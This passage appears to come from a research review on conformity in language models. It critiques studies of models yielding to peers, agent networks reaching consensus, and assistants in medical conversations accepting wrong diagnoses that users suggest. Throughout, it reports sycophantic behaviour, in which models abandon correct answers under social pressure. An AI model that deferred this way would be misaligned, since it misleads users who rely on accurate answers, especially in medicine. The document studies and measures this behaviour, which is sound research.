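The average fell from 85% to 72%, so explicit instructions to conform do not account for most of the effect. They had a large effect on Llama 3.3 and almost none on Kimi, while DeepSeek conformed more without them. But the shorter prompts apparently still labelled the agent's view a "private belief" and described who had endorsed the policy. YS had generated those endorsements with an instruction to make dissent carry a social penalty, so an agent can infer from them that it is expected to conform.

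The scoring also defines conformity broadly. A program counted supportive and critical keywords in each statement, and any statement that was not critical on balance counted as conformity. This included neutral statements, though a neutral remark at a meeting may not amount to giving in. Human raters agreed with the program's classification in 82% of the cases they checked and found more conformity than it did, so the program does not seem to have inflated the rates.

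A larger problem is that by the time the agents spoke publicly, they had not only an audience but also the others' statements, including arguments, so some may have changed their minds. YS asked for their private opinions only before the discussion. Asking again in private afterwards, or showing an agent the same discussion and promising that nobody would see its reply, would separate persuasion from pressure.

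Some of the other results are hard to explain as attempts to avoid a penalty for dissent. Conformity was 88% when a few peers had casually favoured the policy and no higher when a chief executive or government had ordered it. In a later stage, one agent openly objected and asked whether others felt the same. Opposition then rose by more than 30 points in 48% of GPT-4o's scenarios. This share was 64% when the objector reported that several people privately agreed, but only 25% when the objector cited an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy. If agents were conforming to avoid standing out, the poll should have been the most effective of the three, since it showed the widest agreement with the objector.

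Role-play is less likely to have affected the results of Shapira and colleagues' experiment, because their models answered ordinary test questions and weren't playing an employee. Hiding the answer from the user made little difference in that experiment. The contrast with the fruit vote suggests that whether an answer is public may matter mainly when the prompt casts the model as a person among colleagues. But Shapira's experiment also used newer models and scored only correctness, so role-play isn't the only difference between the two.

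Deutsch and Gerard's definition suggests a further test of whether a model responds to a group's expectations or just to the mention of an audience. Groups do not always expect agreement, so a prompt could describe one that admires independent voting. A model that responds to the group's expectations should then conform less when its vote is public than when it is secret, while a model that merely associates public votes with agreement would still conform more. Bito and colleagues did not try this, and it would not rule out role-play.

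### Uncertainty and publicity together

An experiment that tests the normative half of the first prediction in a model must vary both the model's uncertainty and its audience. It can then measure whether answering in public increases conformity more when the model is unsure than when it is sure.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an audience's effect on a model's answer depends on how uncertain the model is. Bito and colleagues varied the audience but assigned every model a preference of the same unstated strength. Guo and colleagues measured uncertainty carefully, but none of their three wordings changes who will see the answer or what will happen as a result. Shapira and colleagues varied the audience only on questions that the models had answered correctly, and did not compare confident answers with uncertain ones. A direct test could combine the named and secret ballots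 with questions on which the models' answer entropy is known.

*Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity* (Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence of this kind for people. Sixty participants estimated where a dot had appeared on a screen, rated their confidence, and then saw a partner's estimate. The participant and the partner could revise their estimates on alternate trials. Participants believed that two of their four partners were people they had met that day and two were computers. All four were simulations of equal accuracy. When revising, one supposed person and one supposed computer moved a long way towards the participant's estimates, while the other two barely moved.

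Participants revised more when they were less confident, whichever kind of partner they had. They also moved further towards a partner who had just moved towards them, but only if they thought the partner was human. Mahmoodi and colleagues treat this reciprocity as normative because yielding did not make a partner more accurate. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that participants did not rate the yielding human partner as more accurate than the stubborn one. Reciprocity was stronger when participants were unsure of their own estimate (an interaction of −0.21, p = 0.01), as the normative half of the first prediction implies.

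Twenty of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. When they revised, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex reflected their confidence with both kinds of partner, but it reflected the combination of confidence and the partner's earlier yielding only with humans. Two regions involved in thinking about other minds tracked how far a human partner had moved. Confidence and the partner's yielding therefore seem to be processed in partly separate regions and combined in the dorsal anterior cingulate. Participants saw the same kind of display throughout, so wording cannot explain the difference as it can in Llama's case. But the sample was small, and a whole-brain search found no region that tracked the partner's yielding.

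Researchers could run the behavioural part on a model by giving it two peers with identical track records, one who adopts the model's answers and one who ignores them. Some prompts would describe the peers as people and others as simple programs. The model would match the human pattern if it more often followed the peer who adopted its answers, did so only when the peers were described as people, and did so most on questions where its answers had high entropy.

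## Studies of models exchanging answers and of assistants in long conversations

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher scripted what the peers or the user would say, and often made them all wrong. When models exchange answers with each other, or a user and an assistant work through a problem together, either side or both may be wrong, and each reply depends on the ones before it. A study of such exchanges has to count the benefits of deference as well as the harms.

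### Errors corrected and right answers abandoned

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly on its own. After hearing from others, it corrects a share g of its wrong answers and abandons a share h of its right ones. Its accuracy is then

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g,

so the exchange has helped only if g/h is greater than a/(1 − a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model corrects 60% of its errors and abandons 20% of its right answers. If it first gets 50 of 100 hard questions right, it gains 30 answers and loses 10, so its score rises to 70. If it first gets 80 of 100 easy questions right, it gains 12 and loses 16, so its score falls to 76. It breaks even at an initial accuracy of 75%. A model that defers equally readily on everything therefore raises its score where it is weak but lowers it where it is strong. If it deferred more when it was unsure, as the first prediction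 says, it could keep most of the gain and avoid much of the loss.

Researchers who study sycophancy sometimes call a change towards the right answer progressive and a change away from it regressive, a distinction that *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) takes from earlier work. A low rate of regressive changes means little without the rate of progressive ones, since a model that never changed its answers in response to others would make no regressive changes but would also leave all its mistakes uncorrected.

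### Seven agents in a network

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true or false. In most runs all seven were copies of one model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B). Each agent gave an answer y, which was 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", along with a confidence p and a short justification. A formula then combined the agent's answer with its neighbours':

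score = [αpᵢyᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αpᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼ],

where i is the agent, the sums run over its neighbours j, and a score of 0.5 or more became "false". The setting α is the weight the agent gives itself, from 0 (only the neighbours count) to 1 (only its own answer counts).

The effect of a given α depends on the network, because the neighbours' weights add up. At α = 0.75, an agent's own answer counts as much as the answers of three equally confident neighbours. If it has only two neighbours, they can't outvote it, and if it has six, five must disagree with it to outvote it. The formula also uses confidence differently from the rational benchmark. On a true-or-false question, an agent that is 50% sure provides no evidence, but the formula gives it more than half the weight of one that is 90% sure.

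Han and colleagues compared decisions made in a star network with those made in distributed networks. In the star network, six outer agents each sent a report to a central hub, which decided once for everybody. In the distributed networks, agents exchanged reports with two to six neighbours until they all agreed, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which scored 70% alone.

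| α | Hub accuracy, star network | Outer agents' accuracy, star network | Group accuracy, everyone connected | Rounds to agreement, everyone connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 65% | 74% | 5.8 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 71% | 77% | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 73% | 82% | 3.8 |
| 0.75 | 82% | 77% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 77% | 75% | 80% | 2.9 |

All three models did best at α = 0.75 in both of these layouts, but the third column casts doubt on whether this means agents should mostly trust themselves and listen a little to others. According to the published procedure, the outer agents answered once and saw nobody else's report, so α could not have affected them. Yet their accuracy rose by 12 points between α = 0 and α = 0.75, almost as much as the hub's 13. Either the results vary that much from run to run (the reported standard errors of "< 0.09" do not rule this out) or something else changed along with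 α.

The last column is odd too. At α = 1 the formula ignores the neighbours' answers, so independent agents would stay divided whenever their first answers differed. But these groups agreed sooner than any others, probably because each agent read its neighbours' reports and changed its mind before stating the answer that went into the formula. So α sets how far the formula overrides an agent's stated answer, and doesn't measure the model's own deference, which has already influenced that answer.

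Connecting each agent to more of the others raised accuracy and sped up agreement. At α = 0.75, GPT-4o groups scored 79% with two neighbours each and 85% with six. Han and colleagues also found that dense connections and low self-weighting produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. They report net accuracy and do not separate corrected errors from abandoned right answers. They also do not compare the groups with a plain vote on the seven agents' first answers, which might have been as accurate.

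A group's confidence after a discussion is a questionable guide to whether its answer is right. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMAS*, tested this with groups of GPT-4o mini agents and groups of Llama 4 Scout agents on five sets of questions. They scored each uncertainty measure by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing would score 50%. The best measures based on the group's final output averaged 63% for Llama and 65% for GPT-4o mini. Averaging the agents' confidence over the whole exchange raised these scores to 70% and 71%, and accounting for the confidence of each agent's peers raised them to 75% and 74%.

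The method treats confident peers as credible, although Li and colleagues describe this confidence signal as "not a truth detector". It therefore does not solve the problem of mistakes that the models share.

### Why copies of a model should count for less

Asking three copies of a model is much like asking one model three times. The copies have the same training data and weights, so their answers differ only because of random sampling and differences in their prompts. If they agree, that indicates the answer is stable, which is roughly what the entropy of the model's own answers would have shown. Independent advisers can provide more information because one may know something that another doesn't.

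Copies of a model are likely to make the same errors and mostly agree when they are right, so they seldom correct or mislead one another. Discussion among them therefore changes little except their confidence.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this using a method from safety engineering. Each of three agents fails with probability θ, and a fraction γ of those failures has a common cause. The common cause makes all three fail at once with probability γθ, and their remaining failures are independent. If each agent fails 20% of the time (again an invented figure), a majority vote fails 10% of the time when γ is 0, 13% when half the failures are shared, and 20% when all of them are, which is no better than a single agent.

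Their own test had three different models read web pages about nine chemicals and list the official hazard statements. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 7 of 87, and a small Qwen model failed in 30 of 90. A majority vote among the three failed only once in 90, despite the Qwen model's errors, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have been at least as good.

This experiment provides little evidence about how many errors language models share. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed values of γ rather than estimating it. Changing it from 0 to 1 raised their upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because γ applies to the failures of the best agent, which had none. The formula also leaves out errors that the two weaker models might share with each other but not with the best one. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, they should have failed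 together in about three of the 70 harder runs. They can have done so at most once, because each joint failure would have defeated the vote. But all of Gemini's failures involved a single chemical, so this is weak evidence about models in general.

In another version of the star network, Han and colleagues gave the hub two groups of outer agents, one running the hub's own model and the other a different model. A GPT-3.5 hub matched 81% of the answers from its GPT-3.5 agents and 69% of those from its GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate (77% against 73%). Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards reasoning that resembles the hub's own.

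This agreement could also occur without any deference. Given its accuracy, the hub would have matched about 62% of the GPT-3.5 answers and 65% of the GPT-4o answers if it had answered independently of both groups. It matched far more of the GPT-3.5 answers than that, which may mean that it gave more weight to its copies' answers, or just that it made the same mistakes as they did. Having the hub answer once before it read the reports would distinguish these explanations.

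Soffer and colleagues varied only how peers were labeled, and the models they tested conformed more to peers labeled as coming from their own model family. The benchmark implies that models should conform less to these peers, since models from the same family can be expected to share errors.

### Better arguments and larger groups

The reports in these networks contain reasons as well as answers. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of who writes them. One or two debaters argued for a motion, such as a universal basic income, and one or two argued against it. After each of three rounds, a neutral GPT-4o moderator picked the most persuasive debater. In some debates a larger model faced a smaller one from the same company, for example GPT-4o mini against GPT-3.5. The moderator's instructions did not identify the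 more capable debater, so the moderator could judge only by what the debaters wrote.

The next table averages the published rates for debates in which the favoured side argued for the motion and debates in which it argued against it. The last column shows how often a moderator picking a debater at random would have chosen that side.

| Favoured side | Other side | Favoured side chosen | Random choice of debater |
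|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | One running the same model | 64% | 67% |
| One larger model | One smaller model | 67% | 50% |
| Two larger models | One smaller model | 79% | 67% |
| One larger model | Two smaller models | 62% | 33% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the moderator conforms to the majority. But the moderator had to choose an individual debater, so a side with two debaters had two chances of being chosen. The figure in the first row is slightly below chance, so it gives no evidence that the number of debaters on a side influenced the moderator.

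One larger model beat two smaller ones nearly twice as often as expected by chance. Much of this advantage came from the weakest pairing, in which Qwen 2.5 7B won 85% of rounds when it argued for the motion against the 3B version, while the 3B version won 19% when it argued for the motion. GPT-4o mini won 74% of rounds when it argued for the motion against GPT-3.5, which won 49% in the same role.

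If good arguments are a sign of a reliable source, this is informational influence and agrees with the second prediction. But Choi and colleagues chose topics without right answers, so their results can't show whether the moderator was right to be persuaded. The moderator also had no earlier answer to give up. On tasks that do have right answers, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that an agent deciding on behalf of a group became less accurate when more peers worked against it, or when those peers were more capable or argued at greater length. A capable model also writes well when it is trying to mislead, so a good argument shows that its author is capable but not that it is trying to be right.

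In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, the prompt gave the model a previous answer and stated what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely changed its answer when few peers disagreed, but as that percentage rose, the chance of a change increased sharply over a narrow range until the model almost always changed. It usually changed only when well over half of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o mini changed when 40% to 50% did.

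The rational benchmark would produce a threshold like Gemini's. If a model is 80% sure of an answer and its peers are each right 60% of the time, it should switch when seven out of ten disagree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not state how reliable the peers were, so other combinations of confidence and peer reliability would fit equally well. GPT-4o mini's lower threshold is harder to justify, since when 40% of peers disagree, most still support the answer it is giving up. But the researchers had assigned that answer, and the model may have disagreed with it from the start.

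Thresholds have surprising effects when agents influence one another. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert simulated 100 Gemini agents, 20 of whom started in the minority, answering yes or no to a question about green energy. A minority of yeses always vanished within about five rounds. A minority of noes always survived when all 100 agents saw each other, but always vanished in a lattice, where each agent saw only its nearest neighbours.

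The thresholds for this question explain why the two networks had different outcomes. An agent that answered no switched only when about 95% of the peers it saw disagreed, and in the full network only about 80% did. In the lattice, chance probably left a few agents that answered no surrounded almost entirely by agents that answered yes. Those few switched, which isolated others that had answered no, and they switched in turn. The agents had the same tendency to conform in both networks, so the difference came from which peers each agent saw.

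A few agents that never change their minds can have a similar effect. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) uses equations from the physics of magnets to calculate a tipping point for the ratio of these stubborn agents to ordinary ones. The group can settle on either opinion below that ratio, but only on the stubborn agents' opinion above it, whether or not they are right.

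### Medical conversations

Studies of assistants and users are best for comparing switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, since a user may as easily suggest either. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on questions from American and Indian medical examinations (MedQA and MedMCQA) and on difficult real cases from the JAMA journals. In one experiment, the model first chose between a wrong diagnosis and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the next message suggested another diagnosis, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and asked the model to keep its answer or switch.

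Each cell gives the percentage of wrong suggestions the model accepted, followed by the percentage of right ones.

| Model | MedQA | JAMA cases | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 / 93.1 | 20.1 / 92.9 | 21.4 / 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 / 92.0 | 53.0 / 94.4 | 37.0 / 90.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.7 / 85.0 | 46.9 / 88.2 | 22.4 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5 / 91.8 | 59.7 / 93.4 | 38.9 / 86.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.8 / 79.5 | 47.3 / 84.3 | 60.0 / 88.5 |
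| Qwen 3 32B | 49.2 / 47.7 | 47.2 / 47.2 | 47.7 / 52.8 |
| Average of all 17 | 36.3 / 65.7 | 47.7 / 70.6 | 42.7 / 67.4 |

Shapira and colleagues found that reducing a model's deference to users also made it less responsive to good sources, but GPT-5.2 resisted most wrong suggestions and still accepted about nine in ten right ones. It could presumably do both because it knew more of the answers. The prompt gave no hint of the user's reliability, so the model had to rely on its own medical knowledge to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

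GPT-4o accepted 15% of wrong suggestions on MedQA and 53% on the JAMA cases, where its ordinary accuracy was also lower (69%, against 86% on MedQA). This agrees with the first prediction, but Guo and colleagues did not measure the model's confidence on each question, and the JAMA cases differ from the MedQA questions in more than difficulty.

The study concludes that most models apart from GPT-5.2 tend towards "blind switching", accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Its table supports this for only a few models. GPT-4o accepted right suggestions 41 to 77 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the average gap across all the models was 23 to 29 points.

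The Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters are the clearest cases of blind switching, but they may not be deferring at all. In a second experiment, models first chose between the right diagnosis and a wrong one, then were shown the remaining wrong options one at a time. On the two sets with four options per question, these three Qwen models kept the right answer to the end about 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from choosing at random at each of the three steps. They scored 54% to 70% when they saw all the options at once, so trouble with the format seems a more likely cause than deference.

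The three Qwen models also inflate that experiment's average loss of accuracy, which Guo and colleagues call the conversation tax. On MedQA, the average model scored 16.4 points lower over several turns than when it saw every option together. Without the Qwen models, the average loss is about 7.6 points, and GPT-5.2 lost less than one point. Some of the remaining loss comes from instability. A model that picks the right option from any pair 95% of the time, with independent random errors, will make three correct choices in a row in only 86% of cases, regardless of who suggests the alternatives.

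Guo and colleagues report larger losses when models had to defend "none of the above" against a series of wrong options. The size of those losses is uncertain because the published starting rates are identical to those for ordinary accuracy in every cell, which looks like a copying error. The final rates are still low. GPT-5.2 kept that answer through the whole series on 70% of MedQA questions and 49% of JAMA cases.

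Long conversations can also reduce accuracy without any disagreement. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models that had to question a simulated patient over up to 20 turns were 13 to 39 points less accurate than when they read a complete record. They often stopped too early or failed to act on the findings that mattered. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier research attributing many such failures to the difficulty of reconciling information from different turns, more than to length. Studies comparing a long conversation with a single question therefore need a control conversation of the same length in which nobody suggests a wrong answer.

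*ROUNDS* (2026) gave models clinical findings over several turns, then added opinions from a panel of five clinicians. The models became more accurate as more of the panel supported the correct diagnosis, even where the majority view stayed the same. They evidently responded to how many clinicians held each view, not only to which view had the majority, as the benchmark requires. But they also abandoned correct diagnoses when the conversation contained no new clinical evidence, and they switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they expressed uncertainty.

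Many medical tests measure only how readily models abandon correct answers under pressure. *MedPRESS* (2026) scores models by how many turns they hold out against a patient who keeps pressing. One of its prompts tells the model to ignore any corrections from the user, which may well improve the score but would also make the model reject a patient who was right. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on ten patient records at five levels of pressure. Smaller models gave in more as the pressure grew, and even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave in occasionally.

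According to Guo and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The doctor will agree with you now*, increased the pressure with each turn and recorded whether models gave up wrong answers as well as right ones. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* reports that many models yielded at the first pushbacks. It also describes another 2026 experiment, in which invented sources made models more sycophantic if they came with the question but less sycophantic if they came after the model had answered. Timing can therefore reverse the effect of the same kind of evidence, and in a real conversation the evidence can come at any point.

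None of these medical studies relates deference in real conversations to the model's uncertainty or the user's reliability. Guo and colleagues list conversation logs and token probabilities across turns as future work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends looking for conformity in the messages agents send each other, and warns that biases found in simulations may change when the stakes are real.

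An experimenter can script a user to dispute right and wrong answers equally often, but real users probably object more when an answer is wrong or when they know the subject. Their objections would then be evidence that the answer is wrong, and a model that yielded to them more than would be justified in a laboratory test might be behaving sensibly. To test this with logs of real conversations, researchers could take each conversation up to the user's objection, sample the model's answer many times to measure its entropy, and have an expert who hasn't seen the outcome decide who was right. If users returned often enough, their past corrections would also show how reliable they had been.
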